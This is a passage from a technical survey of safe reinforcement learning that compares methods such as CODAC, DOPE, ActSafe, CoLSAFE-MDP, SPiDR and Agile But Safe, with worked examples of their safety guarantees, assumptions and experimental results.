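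|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that gathered the data | −49.9 | 94 | −1,423 | 2,247 |
| O-RAAC | −64.1 | 139 | −1,247 | 1,196 |
| CODAC, trained for the average | −52.0 | 108 | −847 | 936 |
| CODAC, trained for the worst 10% | −14.7 | 0 | −687 | 348 |

This is the clearest case of bold data helping. The explorer crossed the risky region often enough for the rare cost to appear in the data, and CODAC learned a route around the region that no recorded episode followed from start to finish. A more cautious explorer might have crossed only a few times without incurring the cost, making the shortcut look safe in the data.

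The results are less consistent on the standard robot datasets with random penalties. Training CODAC for the worst 10% of outcomes, rather than for the average, improved those outcomes on only about half of the datasets. Ma and colleagues think noisy CVaR estimates made training unstable. They also chose the strength of CODAC's penalty by running policies in the environment, which isn't an option when experimenting is too risky or expensive.

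Their critic was pessimistic, as intended, but sometimes too pessimistic. On one dataset, it predicted an average return of −128 for the worst 10% of episodes, when the measured average was 265. O-RAAC's critic overestimated returns instead, and on one dataset it predicted an average return of 770,000 for a policy that averaged 118.

CODAC has a proof that, for a strong enough penalty, with high probability every estimated quantile is at or below the true one. The proof assumes that the data contain every action in every state they cover, and that returns have some minimum density $\zeta$ everywhere in their range. $\zeta$ is tiny when disasters are rare. If returns range over 100 points and only 0.5% of them fall in the worst half, $\zeta$ is at most 0.0001. With ten states, four actions and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the proof's allowance for error then exceeds the entire range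 of returns until the data contain about four million visits to each action in each state.

*Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation* argues that pessimism should vary between quantiles, whereas CODAC lowers them all by the same amount. Penalising the whole distribution also seems unhelpful when only the average matters. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) tried CODAC's penalty on a scheduling problem and got slightly worse results than with a penalty on the mean, though the paper expects risk-averse scheduling might benefit.

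### Making bad conditions common

Bad outcomes can come from the environment as well as from the explorer's own boldness, as when the car ahead brakes suddenly. Designers can make such events more frequent without changing how the agent acts. In the driving task of Greenberg and colleagues, the car ahead chooses a new manoeuvre 20 times per episode, and each choice has a 0.002 probability of being an emergency brake, so only about 16 of the 400 episodes in a training batch include any emergency braking.

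If the simulator raises the probability of an emergency brake to 0.02, about 133 episodes contain at least one. Importance weighting corrects for the change by giving an episode with one emergency brake a weight of 0.14 and an episode with none a weight of 1.44, so no single episode can dominate the estimate. The weights in the earlier example were large because the events of interest were rare in the data, whereas here the simulator makes them common.

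Greenberg and colleagues use a sampler that sets the new probabilities automatically, shifting after every batch towards the conditions that led to the worst returns. It still draws 20% of episodes from the original conditions, because the dangerous conditions change as the policy improves. They also restrict weights to between 0.2 and 5 for stability, which introduces some bias. The episode with one emergency brake would count 0.2 times instead of 0.14, making the danger look greater than it is.

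Combining oversampling with the gradual change of risk level described earlier reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of drives by 28% compared with both a risk-neutral learner and the standard CVaR method. In the guarded maze, neither part worked alone. The agent with only the gradual change saw the long path succeed but still preferred the short one, and the agent with only oversampling had the same blindness to success as the standard method.

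The method can't help with dangers that nobody thought to include among the adjustable conditions.

### Extrapolating beyond the worst recorded outcome

If the data contain no disasters, another option is to estimate their frequency from the moderately bad outcomes. This is the purpose of extreme value theory. For many distributions, the amount by which an outcome exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training method on this result, in which the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than $x$ is

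$$\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale, and a larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 episodes have costs above the threshold, and that $\sigma = 10$. If $\xi = 0.2$, about one episode in 4,900 will exceed the threshold by more than 100. If $\xi = 0.4$, about one in 1,100 will. Fifty episodes aren't enough to reliably distinguish these two values of $\xi$, because its standard error is about 0.17. The estimate is even less reliable with off-policy data, since the 50 episodes may have a much smaller effective sample size.

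Recent work reduces this uncertainty by adding assumptions. *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (2026) estimates a treatment's effect on moderately extreme outcomes and extrapolates to more extreme ones, assuming that the tail decays at the same rate for everyone. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the agent so that its worst performance on many tasks can be forecast accurately from its results on a few.

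*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) applies extreme value theory to hedging, where a trader offsets the risk of a financial position. In 3,000 simulated extreme market scenarios, its policy had smaller losses over much of the distribution, including the worst part. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the policy reduces risk equally under ordinary market conditions.

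All of these methods need outcomes that vary in how bad they are, as market losses and a car's distances from the vehicle ahead do. If action A either works perfectly or causes a disaster, its 100 harmless episodes look the same whether the disaster rate is zero or one in 200, and there is no trend to extrapolate.

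## DOPE and ActSafe: optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

An algorithm that explores optimistically can cause harm before the probability of harm is known. Some algorithms avoid this by applying the safety limit to every policy they run, in training as well as in deployment. Before each episode, such an algorithm finds the policies that would meet the limit under every model of the environment consistent with the data, then runs the one with the highest optimistic value.

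Optimism about reward is not always enough, because the permitted set may exclude the best policy. Suppose a delivery robot knows two safe routes, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0.5. Route B passes the foot of a ramp that leads to a third route with reward 3. The robot hasn't measured how slippery the ramp is, so the ramp counts as unsafe under the worst-case model. Since the robot already knows the rewards of A and B, optimism doesn't change its choice, and it takes A every time. To show that the ramp is safe, it would have to take B, giving up 0.5 in reward, and collect measurements there. Enlarging the permitted set in this way is called *safe-set expansion*.

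### DOPE's three bounds

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) applies the principle to problems with a finite number of states and actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Its algorithm, Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration, must keep the expected cost of every policy it runs at or below a limit $\bar C$. It starts with a safe baseline policy whose expected cost, $\bar C_b$, is known and below the limit. The difference $m = \bar C - \bar C_b$ is the safety margin.

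For each action in each state, DOPE tracks two uncertainties, which shrink roughly with the square root of the number of tries. One, $b_c$, concerns the action's immediate reward and cost, and the other, $b_p$, concerns the state it leads to. DOPE uses them in three ways:

1. It is optimistic about dynamics. It collects all the transition probabilities close enough to the observed frequencies, and chooses the most favourable of these models together with the policy.
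2. It is pessimistic about cost. It adds $b_c + H b_p$ to the estimated cost of the action. The factor $H$ is there because a wrong guess about the next state could change the cost of the rest of the episode by up to $H$.
3. It is optimistic about reward. It adds a bonus of $\frac{3H}{m}b_c + \frac{H^2}{m}b_p$ to the estimated reward.

The chosen model may be too favourable, so the cost penalty in the second step is meant to cover the largest amount by which the true cost could exceed the model's cost.

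DOPE's bonus is sized to offset the reward that could be lost by mixing the best safe policy with the baseline. The best safe policy often uses the whole cost limit, so any penalty for uncertainty puts its estimated cost over the limit. Suppose an episode can earn at most 10, the limit is 5 and the baseline costs 3. If a penalty of 1 raises the best policy's estimated cost from 5 to 6, DOPE can still play it with probability 2/3 and the baseline otherwise, because $\frac23 \times 6 + \frac13 \times 3 = 5$. Using the baseline a third of the time could lose up to 3.3 in reward. The bonus adds $H/m = 10/2 = 5$ for each unit of penalty, so adding it two-thirds of the time makes up the 3.3. With the bonus, the mixture looks at least as good as the best policy, which favors exploration over always playing the baseline.

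Mixing also lets DOPE try the robot's ramp without first establishing that it is safe, as long as it takes the ramp rarely enough. An unknown policy that might incur the maximum cost of 10 fits under the limit of 5 if DOPE plays it with probability 2/7. DOPE's penalties for untried actions start out larger than 10, so the probability would be lower at first, but not zero. This limit therefore allows rare disasters, as does the limit on average reward in conservative bandits.

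### Leaving the baseline

At the beginning the penalties are so large that even the baseline fails the test. DOPE therefore plays the baseline for a start-up phase, until its uncertainty about the baseline's own cost is smaller than the margin. Conservative bandits play their baseline to earn a budget of reward, but here the baseline episodes only supply data. After that, Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy meets the limit and regret after $K$ episodes is at most of order

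$$\frac{S H^3}{m}\sqrt{AK},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The average loss per episode halves each time the number of episodes quadruples.

The DOPE paper tests its algorithm on three small simulated problems, with 20 runs each. In the simplest, the agent moves around a circle of three states. Staying in state 3 earns the most, but staying in any state incurs a cost of 1, and the agent may stay only three times on average in a six-step episode. (The paper calls the payoff a cost to minimise, which would make the task trivial, so it is presumably a reward.) The best policy earns 9 per episode. A baseline that may incur only a fifth of the permitted cost earns at most 1.8.

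The main comparison was with OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm that is also pessimistic about cost and adds a reward bonus, but is not optimistic about dynamics. Its guarantee is similar, with regret that also grows with the square root of $K$. In practice, it was so pessimistic that it kept playing the baseline for long stretches, and its regret grew linearly. On a media-streaming task, where the agent had to keep a video buffer from running empty while limiting its use of a fast connection, DOPE's regret had slowed to square-root growth while OptPess-LP still hadn't explored enough. Neither violated the limit on expected cost. OptCMDP, which is optimistic without being pessimistic about cost, had the lowest regret on the streaming task but violated the limit significantly during training.

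OptPess-LP shows that a square-root regret bound can still allow an initial stagnation long enough to cover any period that matters to a user.

### The price of a small margin

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, refined the algorithm. DOPE treats a wrong guess about the next state as if it could change the remaining cost by the full $H$ at every step. But an episode's total cost lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance can't exceed $H^2/4$, however many steps contribute to it. The errors therefore can't all be large at once, and a penalty that grows with $\sqrt H$ instead of $H$ is enough, apart from some smaller terms. The resulting algorithm, DOPE+, has regret of at most order

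$$\frac{H}{m}\left(H^{1.5}S\sqrt{AK} + \frac{H^4S^3A}{m}\right).$$

The leading term is smaller than DOPE's by a factor of $\sqrt H$, but it is still divided by the margin, so halving the margin doubles it. The second term grows with $K$ only through logarithms, but it is divided by the margin squared, so halving the margin quadruples it. The bound on the start-up phase, of order $H^3S^2A/m^2$, also quadruples.

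Yu and colleagues' own experiment shows how much this can matter. It used a version of the three-state task with 30 steps, a limit of 18, a baseline cost of 15 and 200,000 episodes. Without constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

| | Margin of 3 | Margin of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up episodes | 54,000 | 216,000 |
| Leading regret term | 3.1 million | 6.2 million |
| Second regret term | 146 million | 583 million |

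With the smaller margin, the start-up phase could outlast the experiment. The second term dominates for the first several hundred million episodes, so in any realistic run the bound depends mainly on the square of the margin. The bound is also uninformative at this scale because it exceeds 3.6 million, the most an agent could lose by earning nothing in all 200,000 episodes.

These are upper bounds, so the actual regret may be much smaller. When Bura and colleagues varied the baseline, a less cautious one gave lower regret, as the formula predicts, but the difference was modest. It is also unclear whether every algorithm must have regret this high when the margin is small, because the lower bound that Yu and colleagues use for comparison comes from problems with no safety limit.

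DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE over five runs, and neither violated the limit. But the reported regret excludes the start-up phase, where much of the regret caused by a small margin occurs. The penalty in the safety proof also includes $10^4H^2S^2$ times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. At these settings, that term would add almost 200,000 to the cost of a single step even after 200,000 visits, while the limit for a whole episode is 18. No policy could meet the limit with that penalty, so the experiment must have used a much smaller one than the proof covers.

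Yu and colleagues also found a minor flaw in DOPE's proof, which requires that the cost penalty never increase as data accumulate. The penalty can increase when the agent first sees a rare outcome, because the estimated randomness rises. They replaced it with a slightly larger penalty that depends only on the number of visits.

### ActSafe: expand first, then optimise

Visit counts like DOPE's don't work for a robot with continuous joint angles. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) instead learns a model of the dynamics that estimates its epistemic uncertainty. For small problems, this model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain further from the data.

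ActSafe needs a starting set of policies known to be safe, for example from a simulator or from demonstrations. In theory, it adds a new policy $\pi$ to this set if some policy $\pi'$ already in it satisfies

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d.$$

Here $d$ is the cost limit, $P_n(\pi')$ is the expected cost of $\pi'$ under the worst plausible model, and $D$ bounds how much more $\pi$ could cost than $\pi'$. Suppose the limit is 10 and a safe policy has a true cost of 5 but a cost of 9 under the worst plausible model. We can then use it to certify only policies that could cost at most 1 more. Once more data lower its worst-case cost to 6, we can use it to certify policies that could cost up to 4 more, and then use each of those to certify others.

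Reducing uncertainty about policies that are already safe is therefore what makes the set grow. In the first phase, ActSafe ignores reward and runs whichever safe policy should pass through the least certain parts of the dynamics. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward within the enlarged set.

As et al. prove that, with high probability, ActSafe meets the limit on expected cost in every episode. After enough expansion, it also finds a policy within a chosen distance of the best one that the expansion can reach. If a band of unsafe policies separates the starting set from a better region, ActSafe will never cross it, and the guarantee still holds. The number of episodes required grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

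The expansion rule also allows only very small changes to the policy. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each costing at most 1, the dynamics change by 1 per unit of action, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy that might cost up to 1 more can then differ by only about 0.00001 in each action. As and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is hard to evaluate in continuous spaces. Their practical version drops the chain of neighbours and accepts any policy that meets the limit under all currently plausible models. This is still safe if the true dynamics are among those models.

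### ActSafe's experiments

The first tests used a Gaussian process and only ten episodes of exploration on two classic tasks. A pendulum had to swing up without exceeding a set speed, and a cart had to swing up a pole without moving too far from the centre. ActSafe was compared with OPAX, which also seeks out uncertain dynamics but has no safety limit, and with a version of ActSafe that relied on its average prediction instead of the worst case. ActSafe incurred no safety cost during exploration, while the other two were unsafe. But it reached a lower reward than they did, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism. They approximated the worst model by simulating several random trajectories and taking the one with the highest safety cost, so the proof doesn't strictly cover these runs either.

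The larger tests used Safety Gym, with a robot that saw only camera images. Several neural networks learned to predict what would happen next. ActSafe used their disagreement to measure uncertainty and added a multiple of it to the predicted cost. It violated the limit significantly less than CPO and two other methods that learn from images. One of these, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward but incurred much higher cost.

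Before this, however, every method had 200,000 warm-up steps (200 full episodes, or about 4% of training) with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. According to As and colleagues, an untrained network can't be safe without prior knowledge, and engineers could supervise this stage. The harm still occurs, but earlier, as with the deliberate collisions in Recovery RL's starting data.

To test whether expansion prevents stagnation, the ActSafe experiments used sparse rewards, which gave the robot little or no guidance toward the goal. ActSafe substantially outperformed a version that pursued only the task reward. It broke the limit once, in one of the three tasks.

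The safety limit even helped exploration in a sparse-reward version of the cart-pole task. ActSafe had learned enough to solve the task after a million exploration steps, while OPAX succeeded only after 1.25 million and broke the limit on the way. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe had a much smaller space to explore and so reached the rewarding states sooner. This benefit depends on where the reward is, and here it required the cart to be near the centre, which was also safe. If the reward lay at the edge of the permitted area, the limit would more likely slow the learner down.

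### CoLSAFE-MDP: certifying one place at a time

DOPE and ActSafe limit the average cost of an episode. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) requires every state the agent enters to be safe. Its example is a rover on Mars that must avoid steep slopes. The rover can't mix a risky route with a safe one, so it has to certify that new ground is safe before driving onto it.

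Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, has the same two phases as ActSafe. In the first, the rover finds certified places next to ground that might be safe, drives to the one whose safety is least certain, and measures it. It certifies a new place only if it can also return from there. Unlike the conservative method CUCRL2, the algorithm therefore doesn't have to assume that no state is a trap, but the agent must know in advance where every action leads. Once no certified place is too uncertain, the rover looks for reward optimistically inside the certified area.

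Earlier methods of this kind estimate safety with Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSAFE-MDP instead uses a weighted average of nearby measurements. It stores a few running totals for each place, and a new measurement changes only the totals for places within a fixed distance, so each update takes the same time however much data the rover has collected.

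Averaging neighbouring measurements introduces error. To bound it, Murali and colleagues assume a known *Lipschitz constant*, the most that safety can change per unit of distance. In their experiments it is 0.08, and the error bound never falls below 0.08, however many measurements the rover takes. Certifying a place one unit away requires another 0.08 of margin. The rover measures safety by the tangent of the slope, with a limit of 29°, so even with unlimited data it can certify a neighbour only from ground that it estimates to be below about 21.5°, and some safe ground will stay out of reach.

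The comparison was with SNO-MDP, a 2020 method based on Gaussian processes, on real terrain data from Mars:

| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Violations in training | 0 | 1 |

Exploration was about 14 times faster, but the whole run was only 2.4 times faster. The count of certified states can't be right as described, because the terrain has 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe. SNO-MDP is also designed to stop expanding its certified area once its preferred route stays inside it, so a smaller area doesn't show that it explores badly. Murali and colleagues don't explain its single violation. On a synthetic grid, the two methods reached similar rewards with no violations, and CoLSAFE-MDP needed more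 measurements. The saving in computation is therefore well supported, but the advantage in reward rests on one terrain and an unreliable count.

### When the assumptions are wrong

All three safety proofs start from a confidence set that contains the truth. For DOPE, constructing that set requires little more than finitely many states and an environment that doesn't change between episodes. The other two methods also depend on how smooth the environment is. Suppose the Mars rover has measured a 15° slope a hundred times, so its error bound is about 0.10. The slope's tangent is 0.27, and $0.27 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.45$ is below the limit of 0.55, so the rover certifies the next cell as safe. If that cell is the rim of a crater at 35°, the rover drives onto it, and more measurements of the 15° slope would not have prevented this. Murali and colleagues used the same smoothness constant on the Martian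 terrain as on their synthetic grid.

ActSafe's neural networks have no such proof, and their predictions can agree and still be wrong. As and colleagues partly tested this by training the robot for 300,000 steps and then changing its motor gearing and the floor's damping. Without pessimism and the optimiser they use to enforce the limit, ActSafe did not always stay safe after the change. Pessimism also lowered the reward in some cases.

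DOPE's safety depends just as much on starting from a safe baseline. If its engineers believe that the baseline's average cost is 3 when it is really 5.5, and the limit is 5, every start-up episode is a violation. DOPE will keep repeating the baseline until it has enough data. The engineers can check the figure beforehand, but this is slow. If the cost of an episode can be anywhere from 0 to 10, a standard bound requires about 18,000 episodes to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

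## Exploring in simulation and deploying with caution

DOPE and ActSafe both start from policies already known to be safe, and these can come from a simulator. A simulator also allows the clearest separation between bold exploration and cautious execution, because the exploration policy can try anything in simulation and only the finished execution policy controls the real machine.

The remaining danger is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how the simulator and the world respond to the same action. Uncertainty about this gap is epistemic, but more training in simulation doesn't reduce it, because extra simulated episodes contain no information about how slippery the real floor is. The execution policy therefore has to be cautious about errors in the simulator.

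### Training in many simulators at once

Engineers usually deal with the gap through *domain randomisation*, which means training one policy in many versions of the simulator. The designer picks a range for each uncertain property, such as friction, mass or motor strength, and every version gets values drawn at random from those ranges. With a safety limit $d$, the task becomes

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] \le d,$$

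where $\xi$ is one draw of the properties, and $J_\xi$ and $C_\xi$ are the policy's expected reward and cost in that version.

The limit applies only to the average over all versions. This average, like an average over episodes, can hide a dangerous case, and the real robot may resemble the most dangerous version.

All the versions of the simulator can also share the same mistake. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses once between two actions. Each action can lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state with neither. Suppose the chance of reaching the rewarding state is 60% for the first action and 50% for the second in every simulator, but 70% and 60% in reality. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching that state yields a total discounted reward of 9 and a total discounted cost of 9. If the cost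 limit is 5.4, the first action meets it exactly in simulation and earns more reward than the second, so training chooses it. In reality, its expected cost is 6.3. The second action would have met the limit, but no weighting of the simulators would make the method choose it.

### Adding the simulators' disagreement to the cost

SPiDR keeps domain randomisation and changes only the cost. At each training step, it passes the current state and action to $n$ extra simulators with different properties and measures how widely their predictions of the next state spread:

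$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a), \qquad v(s,a) = \sum_j \text{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is simulator $i$'s prediction for component $j$ of the next state, such as a speed or a joint angle, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose four simulators with different tyre grip predict that a car's next speed will be 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2 metres per second. The variance is 0.025, so with $\lambda = 40$ the penalty adds 1 to the step's cost. If the predictions were ten times closer together, the penalty would be 0.01. A standard constrained algorithm then trains the policy on the penalised cost, which leads the policy away from situations where the outcome depends heavily on unmeasured properties.

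If the simulator puts the robot a distance $D$ from where it would really end up, and the expected future cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then the simulator's estimate of that cost is wrong by at most $LD$. Adding at least $LD$ to the cost at every step therefore gives an upper bound on the real total. As and colleagues use this bound to prove that any policy whose penalised cost meets the limit in simulation also meets it, on average, in the real world.

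Nobody can measure $D$ beforehand, so the practical method relies on $\lambda v$ being at least as large as the penalty the proof requires. As and colleagues show that a suitable $\lambda$ exists under further assumptions, two of which are demanding. First, the real dynamics must be close to the mixture of the randomised simulators, in a sense that rules out any real outcome that no simulator can produce. Second, the predictions must always have some minimum spread. This is needed because the error $D$ is a distance and $v$ is a squared distance, so when the simulators nearly agree, $v$ shrinks much faster than the error it must cover.

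The spread also mixes disagreement between simulators with randomness in the outcome. In the two-action example, the simulators are identical, but $v$ is not zero because the outcome is random. It is 0.24 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, so the penalty is slightly larger for the second, which is the safe action. A larger $\lambda$ would tighten the limit for both actions, but none of that tightening would come from disagreement between simulators.

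### A race car and a robot dog

As and colleagues trained every policy entirely in simulation, then tested the method on two real machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal past three obstacles. Each collision had a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, and each step outside the arena had a cost of 1. A Unitree Go1 robot dog had to follow speed and turning commands, with a cost of 1 for each step in which a joint entered the outer 25% of its range, where the legs can hit each other. They trained policies from five random seeds and ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

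SPiDR met the cost limit on both real machines. Ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real machines, and the same thing happened when the researchers changed the learning algorithm on the Go1. On the car, the cautious policy also earned more reward, because it drove more slowly while the ordinary policy often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both policies lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. SPiDR completed every trial without falling, while RAMU, a competing robust method, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. As and colleagues attribute RAMU's failure to its training in a single simulator without randomisation, so the result is weak evidence of how RAMU would perform with randomisation.

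They also tried training the car with a lower cost limit in simulation. This reduced the real cost but did not bring it below the original limit, even when they set the simulated limit to 0 and the training algorithm could no longer find a policy that met it. A lower limit also adds the same caution everywhere, whereas the variance penalty concentrates it where the simulators disagree.

The claim that the policy is safe from its first real-world test holds only if the designer's initial $\lambda$ is high enough. The designer starts with a $\lambda$ that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, tests the policy on the real machine, and lowers $\lambda$ until the measured cost is close to the limit. On the car, the researchers tried values of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and at 45 the policy met the limit and reached the goal. Five or ten trials are enough to check an average cost, but a rare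 disaster would probably not occur in them.

### A fast policy with a learned switch

SPiDR builds its caution into one policy. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a fast policy and a separate recovery policy, much as Recovery RL does, but entirely in simulation. The goal was to make a Go1 run through cluttered spaces, where earlier obstacle-avoidance systems mostly stayed below 1 metre per second.

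The *agile policy* is trained first, without any safeguard. It earns reward for reaching a goal in time and for running fast, and loses 100 points for each collision. Because nothing overrides its actions during training, it learns from their effects without the relabelling that Recovery RL needs.

Next, they run the finished agile policy for 200,000 simulated episodes and train a network to predict where it will fail. The prediction $V$ follows the rule

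$$V(s) = \max\big\{\zeta(s),\; \min\{l(s),\, V(s')\}\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\zeta$ is 1 in a collision and −1 otherwise, and $l$ is negative only within half a metre of the goal. If the robot arrives without touching anything, the negative value at the goal passes back unchanged to every earlier state. If it hits something on the way or never arrives, the earlier states all get positive values. The rule is discounted, but by so little (0.999999 per step) that the prediction covers the rest of the run, whereas Recovery RL's critic reacted to dangers only a few steps ahead.

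The recovery policy takes over when the prediction rises to −0.05 or above. The robot then searches for the velocity that brings it closest to the goal over the next 0.05 seconds while keeping the prediction below −0.05, and the recovery policy follows that velocity. Unlike the recovery policy in Recovery RL, which only minimises risk, this one also optimises for progress toward the goal.

He and colleagues compared three methods in simulation: the full system, the agile policy alone, and PPO-Lagrangian, which trains a single policy with an automatically adjusted penalty on collisions. They trained each with the standard speed bonus, double that bonus, and half of it. The tests used eight obstacles, packed 2.5 times as densely as in the hardest training layouts. Each figure averages three trained policies over 10,000 episodes.

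| Method | Speed bonus | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed in successful runs (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | double | 78.9% | 4.4% | 16.7% | 2.15 |
| | standard | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 |
| | half | 85.8% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 1.87 |
| Agile policy alone | double | 73.3% | 26.1% | 0.6% | 2.55 |
| | standard | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 |
| | half | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 |
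| PPO-Lagrangian | double | 82.5% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 1.69 |
| | standard | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 |
| | half | 49.1% | 7.4% | 43.5% | 1.12 |

The safeguard prevented 74% to 83% of the agile policy's collisions and reduced its speed by 8% to 16%. But most of the runs in which it prevented a collision timed out instead, so the success rate hardly changed. He and colleagues explain that the robot gets stuck where dense obstacles form a dead end. This is a milder form of stagnation, and it appears in deployment even though exploration was unconstrained. The speed figures also leave out the runs that timed out, which makes a method look faster if it gets stuck on difficult layouts.

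Much of the trade-off between collisions and timeouts depends on how the researchers labelled collisions. In the standard version, they raised $\zeta$ incrementally from −0.8 to 1 over the last ten steps before impact. When they marked only the impact itself, collisions rose from 5.7% to 14.7% and timeouts fell from 15.2% to 3.6%. The switching threshold mattered much less, and collisions stayed between 4.3% and 5.8% as it varied from −0.001 to −0.1.

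The real robot reached 3.1 metres per second, and the full system succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs each in a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. In the corridor, the robot collided once with an object that its camera network failed to detect. Even if that was the only collision in all 30 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 15%.

### A stage between simulation and deployment

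Adding a supervised stage with more realistic conditions can reveal a simulator's mistakes before deployment. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes a policy in a high-fidelity simulator before deployment and uses a shield against unsafe actions. This middle stage can expose an error that all the simpler simulators share, such as leaving out tyre grip, if the high-fidelity simulator models the missing effect. As and colleagues designed SPiDR to avoid this stage because high-fidelity simulators need a lot of computation.

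*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the agent keep learning after it enters the new environment. The method, CARL, first trains several neural networks to predict what happens next. The training data comes from many simulated environments whose properties the agent can't observe, so the networks learn a range of possible outcomes for each action. In the new environment, the agent plans with these predictions, avoids plans that might end badly, and keeps training the networks on what it observes. It becomes less cautious as the predictions narrow.

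Zhang and colleagues tested two cautious agents. The first judges a plan by the worst half of its predicted rewards. The second also learns to predict catastrophes, such as a car touching the edge of the road, and penalizes each state in proportion to the share of networks that predict one there. They compared both with an agent that had the same training and kept learning, but judged plans by their average predicted reward.

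In the driving task, the training cars were 0.05 to 0.10 wide and the test cars were up to 0.20 wide. Near the training range, the version that predicted catastrophes did slightly worse than the agent without caution. At the greatest width, it was the only method that completed the turn, driving slowly, swinging wide and sometimes backing up. A pole-balancing task showed the same pattern, with a small loss in familiar conditions and a gain far from them.

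The version that was cautious about reward did much worse. On a simulated runner with one joint disabled, it earned a reward of about 750, compared with nearly 1,200 for the agent without caution and 1,400 for the version that predicted catastrophes. When a robot hand had to rotate two balls that differed from those in training, the reward-cautious version also dropped them more often than the agent without caution did. Pessimism about total reward apparently discouraged useful actions without identifying the dangerous ones.

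CARL reduces violations in the new environment but does not prevent them. When poles were at least about twice as long as any in training, nearly every method failed in nearly all of its ten adaptation episodes, and the more cautious agent only kept the pole up for longer. CARL is therefore suitable where a failure ends the attempt, but not where it destroys the robot.

### What the designer left out, and what caution costs

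Varying more properties over wider ranges does not always protect against an unforeseen difference. As and colleagues widened the throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 for a simulated version of the race car, but ordinary domain randomisation still broke the safety limit. The training simulator, unlike the test simulator, did not model the forces between tyres and ground, so no throttle setting could reproduce a skid in training.

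SPiDR's caution can extend to differences that nobody varied in training. In a simulated walking task, the researchers varied the motors in training but kept the torso length fixed, then changed both in testing, and SPiDR still met the limit. This is probably because some situations are sensitive to almost any error. In a pole-balancing task, the simulators disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright and when the action was large. An agent that avoids strong actions when the pole is nearly upright is also protected if the simulators have the wrong pole length.

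That protection is weaker when the mismatch affects a situation that the simulators treat as harmless. He and colleagues trained their agile policy only with cylindrical obstacles, and the real robot sometimes trembled beside a wall unless they added false distance readings in training. Without random disturbances to its motors in training, it hit its head on the ground while running. They added each fix after anticipating or noticing a particular problem. The network that predicts failure learned only from stationary obstacles, and He and colleagues expect collisions with objects that move faster than the recovery policy can. However, the robot carried a 12 kg load, although training had varied its mass by only 1.5 kg.

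Wider ranges also reduce performance, because a policy without information about the actual conditions must behave acceptably in all of them. If a floor may be dry enough for 3 metres per second or so wet that only 1 is safe, a policy with no memory has to use one speed for both. A policy with memory could brake gently and then adjust its speed based on how much the robot slid. As and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy under domain randomisation generally needs such memory, but they train policies without it for simplicity. He and colleagues also left it out, partly because switching between two policies could disrupt the memory of each.

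SPiDR's penalty adds to this cost, and its size depends heavily on the ranges the designer chooses. If the next state changes in proportion to the throttle setting, widening the range from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the variance 16 times larger, so the same $\lambda$ would produce 16 times the penalty. In a pole-balancing test with four range sizes, a $\lambda$ of 0.6 always kept the policy within the limit but gave up some reward, and the amount varied with the range size. Across the six simulated tasks in the 2025 paper, SPiDR met every limit without a large loss of reward. In HumanoidWalk, the penalty barely exceeded the true gap in cost between training and testing, and reward stayed close to the best achievable. As and colleagues warn that where the penalty greatly exceeds the gap, the agent may avoid high-reward places that are actually safe, only because the simulators' predictions differ there.

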